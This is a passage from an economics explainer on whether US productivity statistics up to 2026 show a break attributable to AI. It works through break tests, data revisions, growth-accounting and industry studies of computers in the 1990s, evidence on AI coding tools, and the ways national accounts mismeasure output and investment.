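These are best cases because they assume that average growth before the change and the date of the change are both known. Average growth is never known exactly. If the baseline is the 12 years of the 2007–19 cycle and s is 1.25, the chance of detecting a one-point rise stays just below 80 percent however many later years are included, because the baseline is too uncertain. A stable baseline of 33 years would be enough to reach 80 percent, but the wait would be about 20 years, compared with about 12 when the baseline is known. If the date of the change is unknown, the stricter threshold for the largest F nearly doubles the number of years required, even with a known baseline.

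The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last. It understates the uncertainty in average growth if good years tend to follow good years, and overstates it if swings reverse themselves. Labor productivity growth varied by seven points across 2020, 2021 and 2022 but averaged 2.0 percent, because the later fall offset much of the earlier jump. The value of 2.3 for s therefore overstates the uncertainty in the average, and 1.25 is probably more accurate for judging the period as a whole.

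A break test can therefore rule out an explosion in growth quickly, but it may need a generation to confirm a smaller but still historic improvement. If productivity growth jumped by five percentage points, the test would detect it within a year or two under any row of the table.

### From the pandemic to 2026

Growth of labor productivity and TFP moved in different directions during the pandemic. The table uses FRED's annual figures for private nonfarm business.

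| Year | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.6% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

In 2021, TFP grew almost twice as fast as labor productivity because capital per hour fell as people returned to work. By the growth-accounting identity, and allowing for the change in the mix of workers, this fall reduced labor productivity growth by roughly 1.4 percentage points. In 2020, capital per hour had risen as people stopped working, which contributed to that year's 5.5 percent rise in labor productivity.

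Labor productivity grew an average of 2.5 percent a year in 2023–25, one percentage point faster than in 2007–19. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew an average of 1.3 percent a year, only 0.4 points above its average since 1987. BLS noted in its March 2026 release that TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025. This weakens the argument for a new trend, though two years are too few to conclude much.

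BLS later raised its figures for nonfarm business labor productivity growth to 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to the Polish business newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Quarterly growth picked up during 2026, from an annual rate of 0.8 percent to 2.1 and then 3.6 percent. But the 2.1 percent gain that The Tribune reported for the year to the third quarter only equals the average since 1947.

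Manufacturing has contributed little to the improvement. Its labor productivity grew 0.5 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, according to the BLS. That was more than the 0.1 percent of the previous business cycle but far below the sector's average of 2.1 percent since 1987. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent.

### How revisions move the evidence

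Each of these figures is provisional. The table shows how the annualized growth of US labor productivity changed between publications.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 was revised down mainly because the estimate of output growth fell from 2.6 to 1.5 percent, as Trading Economics reported. A one-quarter revision of 1.2 points at an annual rate changes the level of productivity by only about 0.3 percent. This has little effect on a seven-year average, but it matters more for identifying a shift from the last four or five quarters.

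The 3.6 percent figure for the third quarter of 2026 will probably change too. Three weeks after BLS published it, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Nonfarm business produces about 76 percent of GDP. If that sector produced all the extra output and the estimate of hours didn't change, productivity growth would rise to about 4.8 percent for the quarter and 2.4 percent over the year. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reported that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because BLS had changed its figures for software prices. Some of the apparent acceleration would then come from the new price figures.

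Changes to the hours data can last longer. Early in 2026, BLS's lower estimates of hours helped raise average productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.2 percentage points a year, more than a quarter of the difference between growth in the current business cycle and the slower growth in the last one. In November 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics adopted a new way of measuring labor input and left its output figures unchanged. According to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026), the new method raised average annual productivity growth for 1997–2024 from 1.1 to 1.3 percent, and the total increase over the period from 34.0 to 40.7 percent.

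Revisions to only the recent years of data can make a break in productivity growth appear or vanish. Formal tests treat the latest published series as exact, so they do not allow for such revisions. A revision that raises growth equally in every year does not create a break, because it raises the average equally before and after any date.

### The dispute over a new break

Some analysts think trend productivity growth has already picked up. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dated the acceleration to the start of 2023 and calculated average growth of 2.7 percent a year through the third quarter of 2025, well above trend. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warned against reading much into single quarters but also described firm growth since late 2022. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) went further and said in its title that a revival appears to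 be under way.

Average growth depends heavily on the starting point. In figures from The Productivity Institute that also end in the third quarter of 2025, growth averaged 2.0 percent a year since the end of 2019 and 1.3 percent since the start of 2021. With Batten's starting point, the average is 2.7 percent. His period begins right after the drop of 2022, and the one from 2021 begins near the pandemic peak, so both starting points distort the average. The end of 2019 is a better start because it predates the disruption and was the peak of a business cycle.

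Productivity growth after 2022 was not a catch-up to the pre-pandemic trend. In the annual data, output per hour in 2022 was still about 1.3 percent above the level it would have reached by growing 1.5 percent a year from 2019, and by 2025 it was more than 4 percent above that path. Skeptics can still argue that productivity was recovering from a surge in hiring. Firms that hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 may have needed a year or two to put the new staff to good use, which would have depressed productivity in 2022 and raised it afterwards. The gain would then have been a one-time rise in the level of productivity.

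The lack of data is harder to get around. The current cycle covers 27 quarters, or less than seven years. Its lead of 0.7 points over the 12-year baseline of 2007–19 has a standard error of about 0.6 if s is 1.25. A gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if average growth had not changed. Even if the old average had been known exactly, a true rise of 0.7 points would have had less than a one in three chance of reaching significance by now, so a nonsignificant result is likely whether or not growth has risen by that much.

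The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of about 1.9, so a lasting acceleration of two points or more since 2019 looks unlikely. The estimate is less informative about a change that began in the past year. Growth over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 was 0.6 points above the 2007–19 average, but with only one year of data, the underlying rate could still have risen by as much as three points.

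How strong the recent figures look also depends on the baseline. A rate of 2.2 percent is clearly better than that of 2007–19, the weakest of the last three complete cycles, but it is almost the same as the average since 1947 and well below the pace of 1995–2004. If a break did occur around 2020, it has so far returned productivity growth to about its average since 1947. Economists cannot tell from economy-wide totals whether technology was responsible.

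## Industry and firm data on the role of technology

Several possible causes can coincide with a break in productivity growth. In the mid-1990s, for example, computer prices were falling faster, the economy was booming and statisticians were changing how they measured prices. Economists have two main ways to separate such causes. They can use growth accounting to calculate how much growth a technology should have produced, or they can check whether productivity growth increased more in industries that use the technology heavily than in others.

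### Assigning growth to computers

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, split capital in the growth-accounting identity into computers, software, communication equipment and everything else. Each type's contribution to output growth is its share of income times the growth of its stock. Nobody records the income that computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated it:

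computers' income share = (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of computers ÷ total income

They assumed that every type of capital earns the same net return, which was about 4 percent in 1997. Personal computers lost about 30 percent of their value that year to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling prices. A $1,000 computer therefore had to bring in $680 a year to be as good an investment as a building.

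In the early 1990s, computers accounted for about 1.4 percent of income and their stock grew 17 percent a year, so they contributed 0.24 percentage points to annual output growth. In 1996–99 they contributed about 0.6 points. Including software and communication equipment, the contribution of information technology (IT) rose from about 0.5 points to 1.1 between the two periods.

Labor productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a point of this to the use of IT and another quarter point to TFP growth in making computers and their chips. Together, these explained about two-thirds of the acceleration. They inferred the TFP growth from prices. If chips get much cheaper while chipmakers pay as much as before for labor and materials, the chipmakers must be getting more output from each unit of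 input.

Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, also concluded that IT drove the acceleration in productivity, but estimates of IT's contribution varied. They estimated that computer hardware alone contributed 0.36 percentage points a year in 1996–98, about three-fifths of Oliner and Sichel's figure. They used a broader definition of output, which included housing services, and assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Karl Whelan assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them, and estimated a contribution of more than 0.8 points. Michael Kiley subtracted the cost of disruption while firms install new machines, and estimated a negative contribution.

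None of these calculations tests whether computers are useful. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (Stiroh 2001) gives the extreme case of firms that buy equipment and never use it. Growth accounting would still show a contribution from capital. Because total output growth is fixed, the waste would appear as lower TFP growth.

Outside durable goods manufacturing, productivity grew 0.86 percentage points a year faster in 1995–99 than its earlier trend. Robert Gordon attributed 0.63 points of that to the business cycle, 0.14 to new methods of measuring prices and 0.05 to a better-qualified workforce. That left 0.04 points for everything else, including the effect of several years of heavy investment in computers.

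### Comparing industries before and after 1995

Stiroh's answer was to look at individual industries. If the boom had simply raised productivity everywhere, heavy users of IT should have gained no more than light users. He tested this with a regression, in a working paper that became a journal article in 2002:

productivity growth of industry i in year t = α + βD + γC + δ(D × C) + error

D is 1 after 1995 and 0 before. C is 1 for heavy users, the industries that used IT more intensively than the median industry in 1995, and 0 for light users, which are all the others. Light users grow at rate α before 1995 and α + β afterwards. Heavy users grow at α + γ before and α + γ + β + δ afterwards. The coefficient δ is the extra acceleration of heavy users. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If growth rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percent among light users and from 1.2 to 3.0 percent among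 heavy users, δ is 1.8 minus 0.5, or 1.3 percentage points.

δ measures the effect of IT only if growth in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. A boom that raises growth equally everywhere does not bias δ, because β captures it. But the late 1990s also brought a stock market boom, which may have inflated the measured output of securities brokers, an industry where productivity soared. The test also assumes that industries did not buy computers because they expected to grow. Stiroh grouped industries by their IT intensity in 1995 so that later events could not affect the grouping, but he acknowledged that firms may have invested in anticipation of growth.

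The method also assumes that one group's IT doesn't affect the other group's productivity. If computers helped light users too, for instance by making their suppliers more efficient, β would include part of the benefit, and δ would be too small. An innovation that helped every industry equally would produce a δ of zero.

Stiroh had data on both output and capital for 57 industries. His results depended on how he measured IT intensity.

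| Measure of IT intensity in 1995 | Extra acceleration of heavy users |
|---|---|
| IT's share of the industry's capital | 1.4 points, significant |
| Above the median on at least two of the three measures | 1.3 points, significant |
| IT capital relative to output | 1.1 points, p = 0.14 |
| IT capital per worker | 0.5 points, not significant |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. Stiroh preferred the first measure, on which light users barely accelerated. The estimate remained substantial without the two industries that make IT and two financial industries with unusually large gains, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15).

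He then added up the contributions of 61 industries to the national acceleration. The 26 heavy users contributed 0.66 points, the two IT makers 0.16 and the other 33 industries 0.08. The 0.66 points include everything that raised growth in those 26 industries, not just the effect of computers.

The timing of IT investment provides better evidence for a causal effect. Industries whose IT capital per worker grew fastest in the early 1990s had faster productivity growth in 1995–99, even after Stiroh controlled for their earlier growth and other inputs. Other equipment did not predict faster growth in this way. *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* also found a long lag between ICT investment and productivity gains in US industry data, with lower measured TFP while firms were still reorganizing.

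### The missing gains in manufacturing

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, questioned how much IT had done for the industries that use it. The title refers to Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They studied 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009, using a regression that does not require a break date:

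log output per worker of industry j in year t = industry constant + year constant + b(t) × IT intensity of industry j + error

IT intensity is the share of an industry's investment that goes to computers. The industry constant removes permanent differences between industries, and the year constant removes anything that affects all of manufacturing. The coefficient b(t) is zero in 1980 and measures how much more productivity has risen since then in industries with higher IT intensity.

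Across all of manufacturing, an industry one standard deviation higher in IT intensity gained an extra 10 percent or so per decade. Almost all of this came from the industries that make computers. Without them, the advantage peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s and had disappeared by 2009.

Spending on computers may be a poor measure of technology use, since much of a factory's computing power is inside its machines. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used a survey of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 industries. Industries that used more of these technologies had faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but the advantage stopped growing after 1999.

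Output in the IT-intensive industries fell relative to other industries from the 1990s, and productivity rose only because employment fell even faster. This is surprising because a technology that cuts costs should allow an industry to lower its prices and sell more. Unmeasured improvements in quality could explain the fall in real output, but not the fall in the dollar value of sales. Acemoglu and colleagues found no simple explanation for both. One possibility is that weaker factories closed for reasons unrelated to computers, which would raise the average productivity of those left.

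These findings don't overturn Stiroh's, because he studied the whole economy, most of which is not manufacturing. Much of the 1990s revival came from retailers that used computers to manage deliveries and stock, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026). But Acemoglu and colleagues noted that Stiroh's estimates did not show that IT gains were specific to services. On balance, there is strong evidence that making computers raised productivity in the 1990s. There is also good evidence that using them raised it in the late 1990s, but the results vary with the measure and the sample.

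### Finding AI in the industry data

Growth accounting will almost certainly show a contribution from AI. Suppose AI servers are worth 1 percent of a year's output, lose 30 percent of their value each year and earn a net return of 5 percent. By Oliner and Sichel's formula, their income share is 0.35 percent. If the stock of servers grows 60 percent a year, it contributes 0.21 percentage points to output growth. The formula would give the same result if the servers stood idle, so a positive contribution during an investment boom is weak evidence that AI makes workers more productive.

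Industry comparisons are more informative, but Stiroh's measure of intensity no longer works well. Most firms rent AI through subscriptions, so the hardware appears in the accounts of cloud companies rather than those of the industries that use it. Survey results on AI use by firms and workers vary widely. TechInformed reported on a Federal Reserve note that compared three US surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI and 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, while 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures measure different things, so a coefficient estimated with one survey cannot be applied to another. Random errors in an adoption measure also pull the estimated effect toward zero.

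The alternative is to measure how much of an industry's work AI could do. At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas designed such a test for 59 industries in *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*. They take estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could strongly affect, then average them for each industry, weighted by its 2021 mix of occupations. If half an industry's employees are in jobs with 60 percent exposure and half are in jobs with 10 percent, the industry's exposure is 35 percent. The employment data predate ChatGPT, so an industry's later success with AI cannot influence the measure. The drawback is that exposed industries may not be using AI much.

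Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared industries' AI adoption rates with their productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. Each additional percentage point of adoption was associated with 0.2 percentage points more annual productivity growth. The relationship was statistically significant, but adoption explained only 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

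The Dallas Fed found a similar pattern in July 2026 using an index of exposure. More exposed industries had significantly faster productivity growth over the previous two years. Productivity growth in three sectors it singled out averaged 3.7 percent a year from early 2024, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy.

These regressions are weaker than Stiroh's because they relate AI to the level of recent growth, not to the change in growth since AI arrived. Software companies, for example, could both adopt AI early and have had fast productivity growth for decades. Çakır Melek and Miller came closer to a before-and-after test by examining how each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since 2010–19. In the Kansas City Fed's data, adoption explained only 3 percent of the variation in those changes, and a few industries accounted for most of the national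 improvement. The contributions also depend on an industry's size, so this test still differs somewhat from Stiroh's.

The first estimate is also too large to be purely an effect of AI. If an average of just 5 percent of firms had been using AI, a causal effect of 0.2 points per percentage point of adoption would have added one point to annual growth. That is at least twice what The Economist obtained for 2025 from data on working hours and time savings, in a calculation it considered too generous.

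A proper before-and-after comparison could easily miss an effect of realistic size. Stiroh's estimate of 1.1 points, with a p-value of 0.14, implies a standard error of about 0.75 points. At that level of noise, the true difference would have to be about 2.1 points a year for a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Suppose that over three years, the share of working hours that use AI rises by 10 percentage points more in exposed industries than in others, and that AI cuts the time needed for that work by a quarter. Productivity would then grow about 0.8 points a year faster in exposed industries, and the test would have roughly a one in five chance of detecting the difference.

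Firm-level data offer larger samples, but profitable and well-managed firms may adopt AI sooner and would be more productive anyway. Researchers can match adopters with similar firms, but only on characteristics they can observe. Surveys avoid this comparison by asking managers directly about results. The Economist cited a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues in which nine out of ten senior managers reported no measurable improvement in labor productivity from AI.

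### From code to finished software

Evidence from individual tasks is much more favorable to AI, and the most detailed example comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

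They measured output at successive stages. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and a release is a version ready for users. The table shows the percentage increase 21–30 weeks after adoption, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Autonomous agents |
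|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 (18) | 741 (19) | 658 (75) |
| Commits | 36 (3) | 109 (3) | 34 (2) |
| Pull requests | 11 (3) | 65 (2) | 72 (6) |
| Projects worked on | 14 (2) | 26 (1) | 14 (0.4) |
| Releases | 10 (4) | 20 (3) | Not measured |

Adding across the columns gives the cumulative effect of all three generations of tools. Commits rise by about 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The releases figure excludes autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves.

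Developers may adopt new tools when they are about to work harder, so Demirer and colleagues also examined two products that contain no AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting increase of 23 percent, far below the 109 percent for agents working alongside developers. The smaller effect on releases is less certain. It was 29 percent for users of Claude Code, with a standard error of 6, but close to zero for users of the two other agents in that category. The researchers cannot tell whether the tools or their users explain the difference.

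Other studies of programming found smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code? (2026)* used a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomized trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. The tools have improved quickly since then, and among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in late 2025.

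Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, since people still have to review the code, decide what to build and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. In a simplified two-stage version, where coding and the later human work each account for half of costs, 180 percent more code raises finished output by 24 percent, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26 percent. Further gains would have to come from faster review and release, or from AI taking over those stages too.

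More releases don't guarantee more value for users either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Many of the additional apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether those apps were poor or people needed time to discover them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may be more valuable.

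### From task gains to national productivity

Even where task gains reach the finished product, the effect on the whole economy depends on how much of the economy those tasks represent. For small changes:

aggregate productivity gain ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × fraction of their cost saved

The Economist estimated generative AI's contribution to US productivity growth by multiplying the increase in its use by the average productivity gain from using it. The share of US working hours that involved generative AI rose 1.6 percentage points, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth over the year.

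That range assumes workers use all the time they save productively, but some may take longer breaks or spend the time checking and correcting what the AI produced. The saving also applies only to labor, which is one part of total costs. If workers use the saved time to produce more with the same buildings and equipment, output rises by the saving times labor's share of income. With a labor share of 0.62, the gain is 0.15 to 0.3 percent until firms add capital to match. That gain is far too small to see in a single year of national data.

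The formula becomes less accurate when savings are large. If AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 90 percent, the formula would give a gain of 45 percent. But total costs would fall from 100 to 55, so the same spending would buy 82 percent more output, even if the economy kept using every task in the same proportions. The gain would be larger if firms could shift toward the cheaper tasks. An estimate based on today's modest savings therefore cannot be scaled up linearly to much more capable AI.

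The gain in this calculation is also a one-time rise in the level of productivity. If AI saves 25 percent of the time on work where it is used, it adds one percentage point to annual growth only while the share of working hours in which it is used rises by four percentage points a year. If it were eventually used in every hour of work, output per hour would be a third higher.

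## Output and investment that the statistics miss

Official output figures may be too low. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody had a good way to measure. But a measurement error hides an acceleration only if it keeps growing. Suppose true growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year while statisticians always understate it by half a point. The official figures would still show growth rising, from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. To hide the acceleration, the error would have to increase from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

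### Better products and new ones

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a phone still costs $800 but is 10 percent better, the index should fall by about 9 percent. If the index stays the same, measured output doesn't include the improvement.

Nordhaus's main example is cell phones. In 2016, BLS still made no explicit adjustment for their quality. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to include and was as good as a separate camera that sold for perhaps $100 to $200. Price indexes also tend to add new products after much of their early fall in price. Nordhaus cites Jerry Hausman's estimate that the late addition of cell phones biased the index for telecommunications services by about 2 percentage points a year over a decade. Phones, phone service and internet access made up 2.3 percent of consumer spending in 2015, so a similar error then would have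 hidden about 0.05 percentage points of annual consumption growth.

Nordhaus also calculated an upper bound on the growth that statistics miss in all consumer IT. Americans bought $1,217 billion of IT goods and services in 2002, about 11 percent of GDP. Consumers bought 23 percent of that, or roughly 2.5 percent of GDP. He assumed that statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year. That would hide 0.25 points of national growth (2.5 percent of 10), but both the 2015 and 2017 drafts mistakenly give 0.025. In his phone calculation, a 2-point error in a similar share of spending hides 0.05 points of growth, so a 10-point error must hide about 0.25.

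Nordhaus wrote that the hidden growth "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. The corrected bound of 0.25 points equals about a seventh of the 1.7-point slowdown of the mid-2000s, but it could explain that much only if the error was absent before then. The bound matters for break tests because it is more than a third of the 0.7-point difference between the current business cycle and the last one. His conclusion about the singularity still holds, because adding 0.25 points to the 1.0 percent TFP growth of 2000–14 leaves it well below its 1950s peak.

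The bound covers only consumers because Nordhaus reasoned that errors in measuring business purchases do not affect national productivity. That is true of inputs that firms use up, since understating the supplier's output also understates the customer's input, and the errors cancel. It is less true of equipment, which counts as investment and therefore as part of GDP. If a third of business IT purchases were domestically produced investment, a 10-point error would understate output growth by another 0.28 points. For TFP, unmeasured growth in the capital stock would offset much of that, but measured labor productivity growth would be too low by nearly the full amount.

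### Services without a price

A free search engine adds nothing to consumer spending. Advertisers pay for it, but national accountants treat advertising as a cost of selling other products. Economists therefore estimate the value of free services separately, often by asking people how much money they would accept to go without one for a month.

The missing amounts are substantial but small relative to GDP. Nordhaus put the value of a 20-fold increase in photographs at about $25 billion in 2015, or 0.14 percent of US GDP. Erik Brynjolfsson and four coauthors estimated in 2019 that counting the value of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 points to annual US growth. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI benefited American consumers by $97 billion in 2024, about 0.3 percent of GDP. Few consumers used such tools before late 2022, so counting this benefit would have added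 roughly 0.17 points to annual growth over two years.

These figures measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. GDP leaves out consumer surplus for every product, including drinking water and antibiotics. Adding it for digital services alone would exaggerate the recent gain. Earlier generations also had free radio and television, so only an increase in the value of free services could hide an acceleration.

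AI can reduce measured output while making people better off. If someone who used to pay a lawyer $200 for a letter gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, recorded legal output falls by $200. GDP recovers if the client spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work, but it never includes the chatbot's letter.

### Why mismeasurement did not explain the slowdown

In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf studied whether such errors could explain the slowdown after 2004. They corrected the official prices of computers, communication equipment and software, and found that this made the slowdown in labor productivity larger. Price errors were already large before 2004, when the United States made more of its own IT equipment, so the corrections raised growth more before the slowdown than after it. The effect on TFP was smaller. They accepted that smartphones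 and free online services had greatly benefited consumers, but argued that most of the benefit came from better use of people's own time, which GDP is not meant to measure.

Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from different evidence. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that produced or used more IT. Without the slowdown, the US economy would have produced about $3 trillion more a year by the mid-2010s. The largest estimate of the surplus from internet-related technology was less than a third of that. To account for even a modest part of the shortfall, IT industries would have had to grow several times faster than the official figures showed.

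Syverson also examined the gap between GDP and gross domestic income, which adds up what everyone earns and should in principle equal GDP. Income had exceeded output on average since 2004. This would happen if firms paid workers to make things they then gave away, but the gap opened before productivity slowed, and it came from unusually high profits, not wages.

Some economists still think mismeasurement grew enough after 2000 to hide an acceleration, though they consider the evidence very incomplete. Neither of these studies covers generative AI, so a new measurement error since 2022 remains possible.

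### Nordhaus's test in other industries

Nordhaus's mismeasurement test works because errors in one industry's figures affect the figures for others. If statisticians miss improvements in computers, they also understate the inputs of an airline that uses those computers. The airline's passengers and flights are easier to count, so its measured TFP growth is too high. A surge in IT that the statistics miss should therefore appear as faster measured TFP growth in other industries.

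He looked for this in BLS data for 1987–2014. A selection of industries shows how varied the results were.

| TFP growth, percent a year | 1987–2000 | 2000–14 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 11.0 | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Data processing and internet publishing | −5.0 | 3.0 | +8.0 |
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 0.0 | 2.6 | +2.6 |
| Air transportation | 2.1 | 3.2 | +1.1 |
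| Restaurants and bars | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Truck transportation | 1.1 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Securities and investments | 4.6 | 0.3 | −4.3 |

Nordhaus's list contains 32 industries, excluding computers and electronics and the information-sector total, which would double-count some industries. TFP growth increased in 13 of them and decreased in 19. In the median industry, TFP grew about 0.6 percent a year over the whole period. Nordhaus rated the test negative because he found no broad acceleration. All four industries within the information sector did accelerate, but their output is hard to measure.

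The test would detect a large hidden surge much more easily than a moderate one. If an airline spends 5 percent of its costs on IT and statisticians understate the growth of those inputs by 10 points a year, they overstate the airline's TFP growth by only 0.5 points. The test could easily have missed an effect of that size. The changes in growth varied so much among the 32 industries that their unweighted average, a rise of 0.2 points, has a standard error of about 0.4.

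AI would probably be harder to find this way than computers were. Nordhaus noted that the test works best in industries with well-measured output, such as steel and corn, and less well in finance and health care. Many heavy users of AI are in finance, software and professional services. If statisticians miss improvements in both the AI these firms use and the services they sell, measured TFP may not rise.

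### Investment recorded as a cost

Even with perfect price indexes, measured output can be too low because national accountants do not count all investment. They count R&D and software, including software a company writes for its own use, but generally treat staff training, new ways of organizing work and much of the cost of preparing data as ordinary expenses. Under new international standards adopted in 2025, data will also count as an asset, but most countries need several years to apply them.

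In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) compared four possible reasons why productivity growth was weak while AI was advancing, including mismeasurement. They favored the explanation that a new technology's benefits are delayed because firms first have to build the skills and processes that make it useful. That work is a form of investment, but much of it is unrecorded. In their model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), official figures understate productivity growth while firms are building up this intangible capital and overstate it once the capital pays off.

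A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, it assigns 10 of them to build AI-based processes. Each year of a worker's effort on these processes creates intangible capital worth one unit, which yields a quarter of a unit in each of the next five years, a return of about 8 percent. The firm has no other capital, and its true TFP never changes.

| Year | Workers building processes | Goods produced | Uncounted investment | Measured TFP | True TFP |
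|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 92.5 | 10 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 102.5 | 0 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In year 1, the statistics show 100 workers making 90 units because they omit the 10 units of investment. In year 3, all the workers are making goods again and the new processes add 5 units. The firm does produce more per worker because of capital deepening, but statisticians attribute the increase to TFP because they never recorded the capital. Measured TFP rises 13.5 percent that year, although technology has not improved.

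For a whole economy, the error depends on how fast investment and capital are growing:

missed TFP growth ≈ a × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of measured output) − c × (growth of uncounted capital − growth of measured inputs)

Here a is uncounted investment as a share of true output, and c is uncounted capital's share of income. In this example, a is 3 percent, c is 4 percent, and measured output and measured inputs both grow 2 percent a year. While uncounted investment grows 20 percent a year and uncounted capital grows 10 percent, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.22 percentage points. When investment growth slows to 2 percent but the capital is still growing 6 percent, they overstate TFP growth by 0.16 points. An economist could mistake this 0.38-point swing in measurement error for an acceleration in TFP.

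Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the unseen investment from stock prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets would cost, and the gap is larger for companies with more software, the researchers attribute part of the gap to intangible capital that accompanies the software. Adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software raised the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. In a slide presentation, Syverson (2022) divided the effect in 2016 into 12.4 percent for software and 3.7 percent for hardware.

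These are large corrections to the level of TFP but much smaller ones to its growth rate. The hardware error built up over almost 50 years, so it averages less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If the software error took equally long, the two together average about 0.3 points a year. According to Syverson, hardware had already entered the second half of its J-curve, in which official figures overstate growth, and software might have as well. In that case, a correction would have made recent growth look slower. With this method, a stock market bubble in AI companies would look like hidden investment, because share prices reflect monopoly profits and investors' enthusiasm as well as useful assets.

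The closest evidence on AI itself comes from individual firms. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), used Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI lowered productivity at first, especially in older businesses, while firms that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. This pattern fits a J-curve, but the later gains were measured only among firms that survived, which probably makes adoption look better than it was. The data also predate generative AI, and losses at individual firms can't be used to measure how much investment the national accounts miss.

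Hiding a large acceleration would take an enormous amount of uncounted investment. Such investment would have to rise by about 1 percent of GDP every year, or some $300 billion in the United States, to hide one percentage point of output growth. After five years, it would be higher by 5 percent of GDP, more than twice the share of GDP that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent on capital in the first nine months of 2026. Uncounted investment could hide a moderate acceleration for a few years. But to hide ten points, it would have to reach about a quarter of true output within three years, and employers would have to be paying for vast amounts of work that produced nothing to sell.

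### Imported servers

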